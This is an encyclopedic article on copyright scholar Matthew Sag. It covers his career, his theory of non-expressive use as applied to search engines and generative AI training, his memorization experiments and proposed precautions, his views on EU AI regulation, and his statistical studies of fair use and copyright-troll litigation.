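# Matthew Sag's career and work on copyright and artificial intelligence

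## Career from Canberra to Emory's chair in AI law

Matthew Sag is an Australian-born copyright law scholar at Emory University in Atlanta, where he has held a professorship in artificial intelligence, machine learning and data science since 2022. Most of his work on technology concerns when someone may copy a protected work so that a computer can analyse it. He has argued since 2009 that US law should generally permit such copying as long as the work's original expression does not reach a human audience, which he calls non-expressive use. He also compiles statistics on copyright lawsuits and on the behaviour of Supreme Court justices.

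The question matters to AI because developers train models on copies of existing works. A language model learns from an enormous body of text and an image generator from captioned pictures, and much of that material is under copyright. If the copying needs permission, developers must buy licences or do without the material, and a US court can award up to $150,000 for each registered work they wilfully infringe. If the copying is lawful without permission, developers owe the owners nothing for the training, though they may still be liable for what the model produces.

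### Fair use and the training of models

Most of the American dispute is about fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Section 107 of the Copyright Act requires courts to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work, with novels getting more protection than factual writing; how much the user took and how important that part was; and the effect on the work's market or value. No single factor settles a case. Under the first, courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. A parody that mocks a song is the textbook example. In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed the idea in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, holding that a new meaning or message is not enough by itself when the new use serves much the same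 commercial purpose as the original.

These factors are hard to apply to training. A developer copies whole works, many of them creative, and usually for profit, all of which counts against fair use. But the copies are used to adjust a model's numerical settings, and nobody reads them. In November 2023, *The Economist* reported Sag's view that a model takes in a book much as a student would, and does not transcribe it "like a scribe in a monastery". Sag reproduces the passage in his *Curriculum Vitae*. The comparison describes what a model takes from a book, but applies less to the copies the developer makes beforehand, which also need a legal justification.

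### From Canberra to Chicago

Sag earned an arts degree and an honours law degree from the Australian National University in Canberra in 1997. According to Greer's April 2022 announcement for Emory Law, *Matthew Sag joins Emory Law faculty as part of university AI.Humanity initiative*, he studied economic history and political science alongside law. From August 1997 to July 1998 he was associate (the Australian term for a judge's law clerk) to Justice Paul Finn of the Federal Court of Australia. He then worked for Corrs Chambers Westgarth in Canberra until 1999, for Arnold & Porter in London in 2000, and for Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom in Palo Alto from 2001 to 2004. His first law review article, written with Daniel Lin in 2002 while he was in Silicon Valley, was about how the difference between source code, which programmers write, and object code, which machines run, affected patents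 and open source software.

He began teaching in a visiting post at Northwestern University, from autumn 2004 to spring 2006. Google was then starting to scan the collections of major libraries to build a searchable index, and Sag spoke to a student society at Northwestern on a panel called "Google Book: Fair Use or Free Lunch". The project clearly raised the question he later studied, because Google meant to copy books in full but show searchers only snippets of those still in copyright.

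DePaul University in Chicago hired Sag as an assistant professor in July 2006 and promoted him to associate professor three years later. During a visiting semester at the University of Virginia in spring 2008, he tried out a draft of "Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology" on the faculty there. The article, which is the starting point of the case for non-expressive use, appeared in the *Northwestern University Law Review* in 2009.

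Sag visited at Loyola University Chicago for the 2010–11 academic year and joined its permanent faculty in July 2011. He spent a visiting term at Melbourne University Law School in early 2013, then became a full professor at Loyola that July and Georgia Reithal Professor in March 2018. He was associate dean for research and faculty development from July 2019 until he left Loyola in June 2022. He also spent a decade as an associate director of Loyola's Institute for Consumer Antitrust Studies. The American Law Institute, whose members draft the Restatements of law that American judges often consult, elected him in December 2018.

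Much of Sag's work in his Loyola years was practical help for people who wanted to mine texts but did not know whether the law allowed it. In 2016 he joined the advisory board of the HathiTrust Research Center, which supports computer analysis of a large shared library of scanned books. He was on the team behind a training institute on the law of text and data mining, which ran online in June 2020 on a $165,000 grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities. He also advised a legal clinic at Berkeley, which was acting for a writers' group called the Authors Alliance, on its application for an exemption from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. According to Greer, the application succeeded and opened e-books and films to text and data mining research.

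### The chair at Emory

Emory recruited Sag through AI.Humanity, a plan to hire 50 to 60 professors over three to five years. The university named four areas for the hires: health; social justice and law; business, economics and entrepreneurship; and the humanities and arts. *Momentum builds for AI.Humanity initiative with faculty hires* (Carini, 2022) reported that by November 2022 the target had risen to between 60 and 75, and that 19 people had arrived. Most of the 19 worked in medicine, computing or mathematics. The law school got two of them, Sag and Ifeoma Ajunwa, who studies the ethics of workplace technology.

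Sag explained his move in the university's publicity. He told Greer that society was "on the cusp of yet another great technological transformation" and that he liked Emory's wish to be at the front of it. He said that much of his research already consisted of talking to computer scientists, humanities scholars and librarians, and that he meant to keep helping researchers with the legal problems they ran into. He told Carini that his legal questions were bound up with philosophical ones about cognition, intention and authorship, and singled out his conversations with Emory's digital humanities scholars in English literature. His work across disciplines suited an initiative that hired across the whole university. In his own notice, *I have moved to Emory University School of Law*, Sag wrote that Emory had hired him through the initiative.

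The sources disagree about when Sag started at Emory. Carini has him joining in April 2022, but Sag dates the post from July, and Greer, writing in April, also gave July as his arrival date. Sag remained an associate dean at Loyola until June, so April is almost certainly the date of the announcement. In October 2024 he became Jonas Robitscher Professor of Law in Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science, a named chair in the same field as his original post. His Emory Law faculty profile, *Matthew Sag*, lists this title.

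He mainly teaches copyright, artificial intelligence and the law, property, and a survey of intellectual property. For the copyright course he wrote a textbook of about a thousand pages, *Extended Readings on Copyright*, which he first released in 2019 and revised every year through 2024. Its Creative Commons licence lets others use it for free on stated terms, and he reports that teachers in the United States and abroad have done so. Its successor, *Copyright Law in the Age of AI*, is of similar length. Emory students and teachers who had used the old book received advance copies in autumn 2025 and again in 2026. As of August 2026, Sag had not settled whether a press would publish the new book, and only the older one had the free licence.

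Sag co-convened the first Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence online from Loyola in March 2022, shortly before the Emory chair was created. He took the roundtable with him to Emory and has held it there every spring since. He gave the keynote, "How to be a good cyborg", at the fifth in April 2026. He has also run a roundtable for copyright scholars every year since 2015.

Sag also helps the law school decide how to handle students' use of chatbots. In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he gave the Emory law faculty a presentation called "ChatGPT, Is now the time to Panic?". He has since served on the school's curriculum committee with responsibility for AI. In September 2025 he published a blog post on drafting law school AI policies, and in October a paper, "AI Policies for Law Schools". He presented the paper to the faculty of Queen Mary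 University of London the next spring. In December 2025 he published three short student guides to AI law and policy, including one on the interests and worries that lead people to want AI regulated.

### Views on AI regulation beyond copyright

Sag has written much less about regulating AI in general than about copyright. He sets out most of his views on general AI regulation in two co-written pieces. In both, he argues that a less flattering explanation fits the facts better than a familiar story about technology or law.

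The first deals with biased images. In February 2024 users of Google's Gemini found that it would draw Black soldiers in Nazi uniform and female popes. In *We are the AI Problem*, Sag and Tonja Jacobi, a legal scholar and his most frequent co-author, trace such pictures to a correction that went too far (Jacobi and Sag, 2024). Image generators learn from data in which white, able-bodied Western men dominate the high-status roles, while women, people of colour and disabled people appear mainly in low-status ones or hardly at all. A model reproduces that pattern unless developers correct for it, and they applied the correction even where the historical facts were not in doubt.

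Jacobi and Sag give four causes. The data reflect both centuries of white male dominance and present inequality. People also want both an accurate picture of the past and a diverse picture of what could be, and these conflict. Someone who asks for an image of a pope might want either, so no single default serves both. Finally, the models tend towards statistical averages, which lag behind changing values. Jacobi and Sag explain how developers steer models with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. They conclude that society is more at fault than the technology.

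That conclusion holds up better for the original skew than for the overcorrection. No engineer caused the shortage of women in old portraits of judges. But the Nazi images came from a product decision, and a system that could tell a historical request from an open-ended one would have avoided them without any change in society. The pull towards the average also comes from how these models work. In 2021, three years before the essay, Emily Bender and colleagues had put more of the responsibility on developers, criticising the practice of training on huge scrapes of the web and treating the result as representative of humanity. Sag recommends their paper to his readers, along with Amanda Levendowski's 2018 argument that copyright makes bias worse by restricting which data developers can use, and that broader fair use would help. Her argument links the essay to the rest of his work, because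 someone who mainly blames skewed data for bias has another reason to want training data to be easy to get.

The second piece, Mei and Sag's *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), disputes the common view that EU technology law is a principled system built on fundamental rights and that other countries should therefore copy it. The laws in question are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services and Digital Markets Acts, and the AI Act of 2024. Mei and Sag concede that these laws use the language of rights throughout, but they call its function "managerial, not foundational". They argue that the EU has to coordinate power across many separate jurisdictions and invokes rights as an administrative tool for containing disruption and geopolitical risk. They contrast this with an American approach that spreads authority among many bodies, regulates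 sector by sector and favours innovation and individual autonomy. They test their claim on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and disinformation.

Mei and Sag say they do not mean to endorse the American model. Speaking to *The Economist* in April 2024 about the fair use lawsuits, however, Sag warned that a defeat for the developers would mean "sending a great American industry to Israel or Japan or the EU".

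*The European Union's AI Settlement*, by the practitioner Gauci (2025), is the fullest application of Mei and Sag's thesis to the AI Act and credits them with the framework. As Gauci describes the Act, providers of high-risk systems must identify risks, apply controls and accept whatever "residual risk" they can justify, as in product safety law. Only some of the organisations that use such systems must assess the impact on fundamental rights beforehand, and they file a summary in a database. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand documents and ask for tests, but no tribunal can stop a system on rights grounds alone after it has passed its technical audit. Gauci compares the arrangement to anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks assess their own risks and keep records for inspectors.

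Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, interprets the same statute in the opposite way. He does not discuss Mei and Sag, but his article contains the main objection to their view. He argues that rights in the Act work as legal thresholds and triggers. The Act bans some practices outright because they are incompatible with fundamental rights, and it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. A system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification only if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. People harmed by certain automated decisions can demand a clear explanation. Pavlidis admits that the impact assessments bind only some users and that the right to an explanation is conditional.

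Much of the disagreement is over what "rights-based" should mean. Gauci and Pavlidis both point to the Act's procedure for systems that comply with every rule and still present a risk. Gauci sees ordinary product safety logic in it. Pavlidis sees rights triggering enforcement, because the Act counts a threat to fundamental rights as a risk, and regulators can order a product off the market. Both descriptions are accurate. Regulators can use the procedure and the person whose right is at stake cannot, which fits Mei and Sag's word "managerial". But a procedure that lets regulators remove a product for violating rights does protect rights. The outright bans are even harder to describe as risk management, and Gauci makes an exception for them.

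The thesis is weakest for the GDPR. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, in the *UCLA Law Review*, agrees that the AI Act departs from a rights-based approach, but it treats the GDPR as the model of that approach. Gauci draws a similar contrast, although he relies heavily on Mei and Sag. Under the GDPR, if a company's plans still pose a high risk to individuals despite its precautions, the company must consult the supervisory authority before going ahead, and the authority can stop it. He finds no equivalent checkpoint in the AI Act.

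## Legal arguments about machine copying and generative AI

Sag first developed his main argument about machine copying for the search engines of the 2000s and later applied it to generative AI. *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (Sag, 2009) compares four disputed services: Google's stored copies of web pages, image search, Google's book scanning, and the plagiarism detector Turnitin. All four copied whole works automatically and in bulk, as raw material for an index or an algorithm, and Sag called them copy-reliant technologies.

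### The argument of 2009

Sag argued that copyright protects expression as an author communicates it to the public. In his view, the harm it guards against is expressive substitution, which happens when people take the copied expression in place of the original. The Copyright Act gives owners an exclusive right to reproduce their works, and Sag argued that courts had not applied this right literally to every copy, including those no person sees. He drew his conclusion from rules like these: anyone may reuse the ideas and facts in a book, courts look for substantial similarity of expression between two works to find infringement, and they generally ignore an unpublished draft if the finished work does not infringe. He also drew on *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), a dispute over newspaper articles in databases, in which the Supreme Court considered what the databases showed their users.

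Non-expressive use means making a copy that only a machine processes. Such a copy communicates nothing to anyone, so it cannot substitute for the work's expression. Sag wanted courts to protect this use through fair use and saw no need for a separate defence. Under the first fair use factor, he argued, a non-expressive use should favour the copier as much as a highly transformative one. Under the third, the copier takes the whole work but nothing significant, because none of the expression reaches a reader. Under the fourth, the use causes no market harm of the kind copyright recognises.

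Turnitin is the clearest of his examples, because the other three services also showed people something, such as a thumbnail or a few lines of a book. Subscribing schools require students to submit their papers, as Gingerich explains in the law journal *IDEA*, and the software compares each paper with other text. It needs a complete copy, because a plagiarised sentence could be anywhere. The software reports how closely the paper's wording matches earlier writing, and nobody would read that report instead of the essay. A student who hoped to sell the essay to a classmate might lose the sale, but only because the detector would expose the buyer. If Turnitin sold its archive as a library of model essays, the copies would compete with the originals and the argument would fail.

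Students sued Turnitin's owner, iParadigms, and in 2009 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the copying was fair use. Gingerich took the case as a warning that courts should be cautious about creating categories of fair use, because such categories depend on a prior commitment to particular goals for copyright. Sag's principle is open to the same criticism, since it rests on the assumption that copyright exists to control what reaches an audience.

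Sag made an exception for software because people run programs and seldom read them, so a rule that excused all copying without a human reader would leave programs with little protection. He also argued that a search engine or plagiarism detector needs nearly complete coverage to be useful, and estimated that clearing the rights for Google's book collection would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion before any royalties. He therefore favoured cheap ways for owners to opt out, such as the file that lists which parts of a website search engines should skip, and thought courts should count an effective opt-out in a defendant's favour.

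### How new the idea was

On his website page *Non-Expressive Use*, Sag takes credit for originating the concept in the 2009 article. He deserves credit more for the name and the general theory than for the legal results, since courts had already allowed similar copying. In 1992 and 2000 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let companies copy video game software to study how it worked. In 2003 and 2007 it approved image search engines that copied photographs to make thumbnails. As Sag acknowledged, scholars had also written about several of these technologies separately. He brought them under one principle in a draft that was circulating before the Fourth Circuit ruled on Turnitin. The blog b2fxxx (2008) quoted the draft's conclusion in October 2008.

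Later scholars adopted the term "non-expressive use" without always sharing Sag's enthusiasm. In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), the law professor James Grimmelmann traced how fair use law had come to favour reading by machines over reading by people. He warned that the logic of non-expressive use would encourage works to circulate in "an underground robotic economy". Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey accepted the principle for most circumstances in 2021. Opponents used similar language. The Authors Guild (2015), asking the Supreme Court to hear its case against Google, complained that three federal appeals courts now allowed verbatim copying for a "non-expressive purpose".

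### The book-scanning cases

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, had sued over both Google's search index of scanned library books and the HathiTrust Digital Library, where universities pooled the copies of the scans that Google gave them. By 2014 HathiTrust held more than ten million works. Someone who searched it for a word in a copyrighted book normally saw only which pages the word appeared on and how many times.

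Sag wrote amicus briefs in both cases with Jason Schultz, a law professor, and Matthew Jockers, who used computers to study literature. According to Sag's *Publications*, they filed substantially the same brief in both cases, at trial and on appeal. More than 60 scholars signed the first one in July 2012. In *Brief of Digital Humanities and Law Scholars as Amici Curiae*, Colman, Schultz and Sag took no position on most of the dispute. They argued that facts about a book do not belong to its author, and that making a database should be lawful if it puts out only such facts. They supported this with examples of research, including a finding that most writers began to treat "the United States" as a singular noun only in the later nineteenth century.

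Judge Harold Baer ruled for the libraries in the Southern District of New York's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust* (2012). He cited the brief in a footnote on "non-expressive computational and statistical research", a phrase close to the brief's wording, and also quoted the finding about the United States. Grimmelmann, who had no part in the brief, told EDUCAUSE Review's *The HathiTrust Decision* (2012) that Baer had drawn on its argument that text mining does not hurt the market for books.

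In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust* (2014), the Second Circuit upheld the search function and called it "quintessentially transformative". Courthouse News reported that the judges rejected Baer's suggestion that a use could become transformative by contributing to science and the arts. They replied that "added value or utility is not the test" and asked whether the use served a new function without replacing the original. Tushnet (2014), in *Success has many copies*, highlighted the court's statement that market harm counts only when the new use substitutes for the original, which is very close to Sag's theory. The opinion lists Schultz and Sag as counsel for the digital humanities scholars, which shows that they took part but not whether they influenced the ruling.

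Google's case was harder, because Google is a commercial company and showed readers some of the text. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), said that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". He readily approved the search index, holding that an author's rights do not include an exclusive right to supply information about her book. He also approved the snippets, given Google's restrictions on them. A search showed at most three snippets, each about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently withheld one page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a single one might give readers all they needed.

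Leval repeated the example about the United States but credited it to the trial judge in Google's case, though it most likely came from the scholars' brief originally. The briefs clearly influenced Baer. The evidence that they also influenced the appeals court is that its reasoning was similar to theirs, but the court had other sources for that reasoning, including the earlier rulings on image search and Turnitin.

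### The objection from generative AI

HathiTrust's search reported where a word appeared, while chatbots write prose and image generators make pictures that people may look at instead of an illustrator's. Benjamin Sobel argued in 2017 that this kind of machine learning is not a non-expressive use, because its output is equivalent to human expression. He also feared that it could replace authors altogether with something cheaper, a larger threat than lost sales of particular works.

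The precedents make the objection stronger than Sag allows. In 2012 Colman and colleagues called library scanning non-expressive partly because the libraries copied books "for reasons unrelated to their protectable expressive qualities". That is true of an index, which works equally well on good and bad prose, but much less obviously true of a language model, whose developer wants well-written text because the model will learn from how people write. The Fourth Circuit similarly found Turnitin's copying "completely unrelated to expressive content". Judge Leval accepted Google's copying because it provided information about the books themselves, and added that someone who copies to make a point with no bearing on the original needs some other justification.

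Sag (2023), in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI*, replied that Sobel was asking about the wrong expression. He argued that copyright law should ask whether a model communicates the original expression in its training data to a new public. A new poem that resembles no particular poem raises no copyright problem, and "new expression shows that the system is working". If new expression were a problem, he argued, scholars could analyse a library statistically but could not write up what they found. He also saw no reason to treat machine learning differently from other statistics. He and his co-authors had left it out of their briefs because mentioning it seemed "unnecessarily specific". The 2012 brief did cite software called the Machine Learning for Language Toolkit, which supports his claim that text mining already included such work.

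The reply works if non-expressive use means only that no one receives the original expression, but it does not show that courts should prefer that definition to one that also considers why the developer wanted the works. The comparison with scholars is also weak, because an article about Victorian novels does not compete with novels. Sag partly conceded this in a footnote, acknowledging that new material that indirectly substitutes for an owner's work may still count against the developer under the fourth fair use factor. More significantly, he conceded that the non-expressive argument fails if ordinary use of a model produces infringing versions of its training data, and he saw no obvious fair use argument to replace it outside non-commercial research.

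### Memorization and the Snoopy problem

The theory therefore depends on how often models reproduce their training data. Sag relied on a 2023 experiment by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on the image generator Stable Diffusion. They generated 500 pictures for each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data, using the original caption as the prompt, and found near-copies of 109 images, or about 0.03%. Most of the 109 appeared at least 100 times in the data. Since the researchers had chosen images likely to be memorized, the rate for ordinary ones should be lower. But Google's Imagen, a more powerful model, reproduced three of the 500 images with the most unusual captions, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such images. Sag took this as a sign that memorization would get worse as models grew.

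Sag then tried to get Stable Diffusion and its competitor Midjourney to produce infringing images. Eight attempts to recreate a Salvador Dalí painting produced obvious Dalí pastiches that looked little like the original. Using a detailed caption for a stock photograph of macaroons and coffee as a prompt also failed to reproduce the photograph. Requests for Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, however, immediately produced images of the characters. None of these images exactly matched an existing drawing, but Sag thought they probably infringed.

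Sag's "Snoopy problem" is that a model trained on a thousand different pictures labelled "Snoopy" learns the traits they share, such as the ears, the nose and the doghouse. US courts protect characters based on consistent, distinctive traits like these, so a new drawing can infringe without copying any particular old one. The same thing happened with Banksy's stencil of a girl and a heart-shaped balloon, even when the prompt left out the artist's name. Sag judged only a handful of trials, by eye, so they cannot show how often real users get infringing pictures. They still illustrate why counting near-copies understates the risk, since Carlini's method looks for one image at a time and would miss an infringing Snoopy in a new pose.

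Sag proposed ten precautions. The first six apply to generative models in general and the last four to image generators:

1. Remove duplicate copies of works from the training data.
2. Consider the model's size in proportion to its training data, because relatively large models memorize more.
3. Use reinforcement learning from human feedback to discourage infringing outputs.
4. Filter the outputs for whatever training fails to prevent.
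5. Do not leave a model unsupervised if people are likely to use it for substantial infringement.
6. Keep records of the training works and where they came from.
7. Replace unique captions with more general ones.
8. Replace the names of artists, trademarks and characters in captions with general descriptions.
9. As an alternative to renaming, refuse prompts that invoke one such name without mixing it with others.
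10. Leave out watermarked images and stop the model from producing watermarks.

Removing duplicates does little to stop a model from reproducing Snoopy, because the thousand pictures of him are all different. Changing the captions does more, because the model would then learn about cartoon dogs in general from those pictures. That measure goes beyond what copyright requires. Sag wanted it partly to help people like Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name was a popular prompt in early 2023. Copyright does not protect Rutkowski's style, but imitations were crowding his real paintings out of search results.

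Supervision is the hardest to reconcile with how some companies release models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical settings it learned in training, anyone can run it without the developer's filters. Sag still rejected the simplest precaution, training only on licensed works and works out of copyright. Very few works created since the Great Depression are free to use, and he thought a model limited in this way would reflect an unrepresentative set of authors.

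### The jagged frontier

By 2026, the evidence on text memorization had become less favorable to developers. Sag's *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* (2026), forthcoming in the *Duke Law Journal*, discusses a 2025 study in which A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, although most models memorized little of most books.

Sag argues that the law is also uneven. A few matching notes can infringe a song, and a recognisable sketch can infringe a character, but an author usually has to show much closer copying of prose. Because the two kinds of unevenness compound each other, a company could train a music model and a text model in nearly the same way and face far more legal risk from the music model. Sag therefore calls the frontier "jagged", a term he borrowed from research on the uneven abilities of AI.

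It is also uncertain whether model weights that could reproduce a work are themselves a copy of it, a question Lemley and Cooper (2026) examine in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. No American court had faced the question. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, though they consider that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI developers in several copyright cases, but this prediction would not help a company whose model readily reproduces Harry Potter.

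Sag is more interested in what companies will do about the risk. He borrows from the economist Ronald Coase the idea that legal rules are where bargaining starts, and he thinks these rules give developers strong reasons to filter prompts and outputs. Judges in the first cases about AI training treated safeguards as relevant to fair use, so a system that often produces infringing material could weaken the fair use defence for the training itself. Filters also matter to liability for each output. Courts hold someone directly liable only for "volitional" conduct, and Sag argues that judges have really been asking whether the company could foresee the infringement and took reasonable precautions. Developers tend to assume instead that the user who types the prompt does the copying. If Sag is right, a developer that knows people will ask for Snoopy and does nothing has a weak defence. It could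 also be liable for helping users infringe.

Sag predicts that filters will lead to licences, as they did on YouTube. The site's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with files that rights holders supply, and lets them block a match or take the advertising revenue. Sag reports that it has paid out more than $12 billion, and that owners chose to earn money from over 90% of claims instead of blocking the video. He sees the same pattern beginning in AI, with settlements between the major record labels and the music generators Suno and Udio, and a deal between Disney and OpenAI.

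The comparison with Content ID fits songs and characters best. Content ID matches a specific recording and shares the revenue from a specific video with the recording's owner. A chatbot's answer may draw slightly on thousands of books without matching any of them, so a filter would find nothing to license. Licensing that grew out of filters would mostly benefit the owners of famous, easily recognised works.

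Sag acknowledges that filters will also block lawful material, including parodies and other fair uses. The 90% figure does not measure this problem, because it records what owners did after a match, and a lawful parody whose revenue goes to someone else counts as a success. Sag had warned more strongly in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) that on platforms with automated enforcement "private interests, not public policy" would decide the terms on which people took part. In 2023 he noted that most copyright scholars thought it difficult or impossible to automate a fair use judgement. Better software might make fewer mistakes, but companies would still have an incentive to block too much, because they can be sued for an infringing picture they let through and lose very little by refusing a parody.

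## Statistical studies of copyright litigation and the Supreme Court

Anyone who relies on fair use to copy works for machine analysis needs some idea of how a court will rule, but many copyright scholars thought such rulings were unpredictable. Lawrence Lessig described fair use as "the right to hire a lawyer", and Neil Netanel of UCLA complained in 2008 that its results were exceedingly difficult to predict. Sag used statistics to test whether fair use was as unpredictable as they claimed. He has also counted file-sharing lawsuits and studied the Supreme Court with Tonja Jacobi. In 2024 he published a ranking of US law schools by academic impact.

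### Predicting fair use

In *Predicting Fair Use* (2012), Sag asked whether facts that both sides knew before trial could predict the ruling. He used more than 280 cases that federal district courts decided between January 1978 and May 2011, according to the paper's entry in Copyright Evidence, an online catalogue of copyright research. He combined the written opinions with court records, company databases and a directory of lawyers.

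For a statistical study of fair use published in 2008, Barton Beebe had coded what judges wrote in their rulings. Sag (2016), in *Empirical Studies of Copyright Litigation*, explains that a judge who has decided against fair use for other reasons may describe the fourth factor, market harm, to match. In 141 of Beebe's rulings the judge found that this factor counted against the defendant, and the defendant lost all but one. If the judges were fitting the factor to their decisions, it does not predict the outcome, despite the near-perfect correlation. Sag and his research assistants instead coded facts that existed before any judge had ruled.

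Sag could not code transformative use directly, because whether a use is transformative is usually what the parties dispute. He instead used a variable called Creativity Shift, which applies when the plaintiff's work is creative and the defendant's is informational, or vice versa, since a change of category nearly always involves a change of purpose. He also coded "direct commercial use", meaning that the defendant sold the plaintiff's work to the public, in a product or service, without adding any labour or creativity.

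The predicted probability of a fair use ruling was 0.38 across all the cases and 0.62 in those with a Creativity Shift. It rose to 0.68 if the defendant had also copied only part of the work, and to 0.87 if the plaintiff was also an individual rather than a company. Direct commercial use made a fair use ruling less likely, but commercial use in general had no detectable effect. That result undercuts the Supreme Court's 1984 statement that commercial uses are presumptively unfair, which the Court had backed away from in 1994. Sag also pointed out that many strong fair use cases involve complete copies, including cases about the search engines and plagiarism detectors he had discussed in 2009.

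He concluded that fair use is more rational and consistent than its critics assume. The jump from 0.68 to 0.87 fits that conclusion badly, because whether the plaintiff is a person is not a factor in section 107, and outcomes can be predictable for reasons other than legal doctrine. The jump also contradicts the theory that fair use favours the underdog, which Sag tested and rejected. Perhaps individuals bring weaker cases or hold on to them longer.

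Creativity Shift also misses some obvious transformative uses. A song that parodies another song scores zero, because both works are creative. Jiarui Liu later measured transformative use directly and found a much tighter link to fair use. *Jiarui Liu on the Dominance and Ambiguity of Transformative Use* (2019), a post on the blog Written Description, quotes Liu's finding that 94% of the dispositive decisions upholding transformative use also found fair use. But Liu relied on what the judges said, so the figure has the weakness that Sag was trying to avoid.

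The law also changed during the 33 years that Sag's sample covers. In *Making Sense of Fair Use*, Netanel (2011) argued that fair use had become fundamentally different from the doctrine of ten or twenty years earlier, and that defendants were winning far more often. Using Netanel's data, Sag calculated that district courts considered transformative use in 47% of fair use cases from 1991 to 2000 and in 80% over the next decade. The share in which they found the use transformative rose from 16% to 43%. The average of 0.38 therefore probably understates a defendant's chances by 2011. Netanel had read a draft of Sag's study. Despite his complaint three years earlier, he called it and two others a "convincing and salutary corrective" to the view that fair use is arbitrary.

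### Why litigated cases are unusual

These figures do not describe copyright disputes in general, because defendants who have clearly infringed usually settle and owners with hopeless claims usually drop them. The disputes that judges decide tend to be those that are close, where the two sides disagree about their chances, or where one side has much more at stake. George Priest and Benjamin Klein made this argument in 1984. It means that a low success rate for fair use does not show that the law is hostile to fair use.

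To show how severe the filtering is, Sag used data that Christopher Cotropia and James Gibson had collected on copyright suits filed between 2005 and 2008. Leaving out file-sharing suits and unfinished cases, he counted 438. Twelve went to trial and 11 ended in summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Another 370, or about 84%, ended in settlements, agreed judgments or dismissals, and the records of such cases rarely show which side did better.

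This filtering complicates Sag's own study. If both sides could accurately predict the result from facts like a Creativity Shift, they should have settled on terms that reflected it, and those facts would predict little in the remaining cases. Since the facts did predict outcomes, many litigants must have misjudged their chances or had other reasons to fight. Sag advises taking selection seriously without giving up on studying litigation. He adds that a forecast based on such data is an argument that the data cannot prove.

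### Mass suits against unnamed internet users

Counting filed suits avoids part of this problem because it includes those that settle. In *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study*, Sag (2015) examined suits against "John Does", defendants whose names the plaintiff did not yet know. Nearly all the recent ones involved BitTorrent, a system that splits a large file into pieces so that many users can download it from one another.

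The copyright owner, or a firm working for it, monitors BitTorrent and records the internet addresses that appear to be sharing a film. It then sues the unknown people behind those addresses and asks the court to order their internet providers to name the account holders. It writes to the account holders, threatening damages of up to $150,000 and offering to settle, usually for $2,000 to $4,000. That is about the least a lawyer would charge to fight the case. The owner collects what it can and abandons most of the other claims.

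Sag modelled the plaintiff's profit as N × (P × Y − Cv) − Cf, where N is the number of defendants, P the average settlement, Y the share of defendants who pay, Cv the cost of pursuing each one, and Cf the fixed cost of the suit. In his hypothetical example, a plaintiff sues 5,000 people, with fixed costs of $100,000, a cost of $1,000 per defendant and an average settlement of $3,000. If 30% pay, the formula gives a loss of $600,000, though the article prints $150,000. If 60% pay, the profit is $3.9 million. Sag used the model to argue that so many of the suits concerned pornography because people who fear exposure are quicker to settle. The law's fixed range of damages also matters, because without it a copyright owner could hope to recover only about $1 to $20 for a single download.

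His database contained 41,769 copyright suits filed in federal district courts from January 2001 to March 2014. He identified the John Doe suits by hand from their titles, and generally read at least one complaint per plaintiff to see whether the case involved pornography. In 2013, John Doe suits made up 1,667 of 3,817 filings, or about 44%, and were the majority in 19 of the 92 districts he counted. About three-quarters of the John Doe suits related to pornography.

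In *Defense Against the Dark Arts of Copyright Trolling*, Sag and Haskell (2018) extended the count to 2016. Their figures for 2013 are slightly higher than those in the earlier article. Jake Haskell had recently graduated from Loyola and practised intellectual property law in Chicago.

| Year | John Doe suits | Other copyright suits | John Doe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 77 | 1,906 | 4% |
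| 2011 | 452 | 1,896 | 19% |
| 2012 | 1,401 | 1,829 | 43% |
| 2013 | 1,776 | 2,057 | 46% |
| 2014 | 2,204 | 2,068 | 52% |
| 2015 | 2,930 | 2,149 | 58% |
| 2016 | 1,362 | 2,319 | 37% |

From 2014 to 2016, the John Doe suits made up 49.8% of suits labelled as copyright cases. They were probably a smaller share of all disputes involving copyright, because lawyers label each suit with a single subject when they file it. In an earlier unpublished check, Sag had found that only about 80% of the district court opinions that dealt with copyright came from suits with the copyright label. Many of the others came from suits labelled as trademark or patent cases.

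### Who counts as a troll

Whether the John Doe suits in the filing data count as trolling depends on the definition. The law professor Shyamkrishna Balganesh had defined a copyright troll as a business that systematically enforces copyrights in which it has acquired a limited interest. He had in mind companies like Righthaven, which acquired rights in newspaper articles to sue bloggers. Sag objected that most John Doe plaintiffs owned their films outright, and that a law firm working for a share of the proceeds has the same incentives as Righthaven did. He instead defined a troll by its conduct, as one that systematically asserts rights it does not have, makes poorly substantiated claims or seeks disproportionate remedies.

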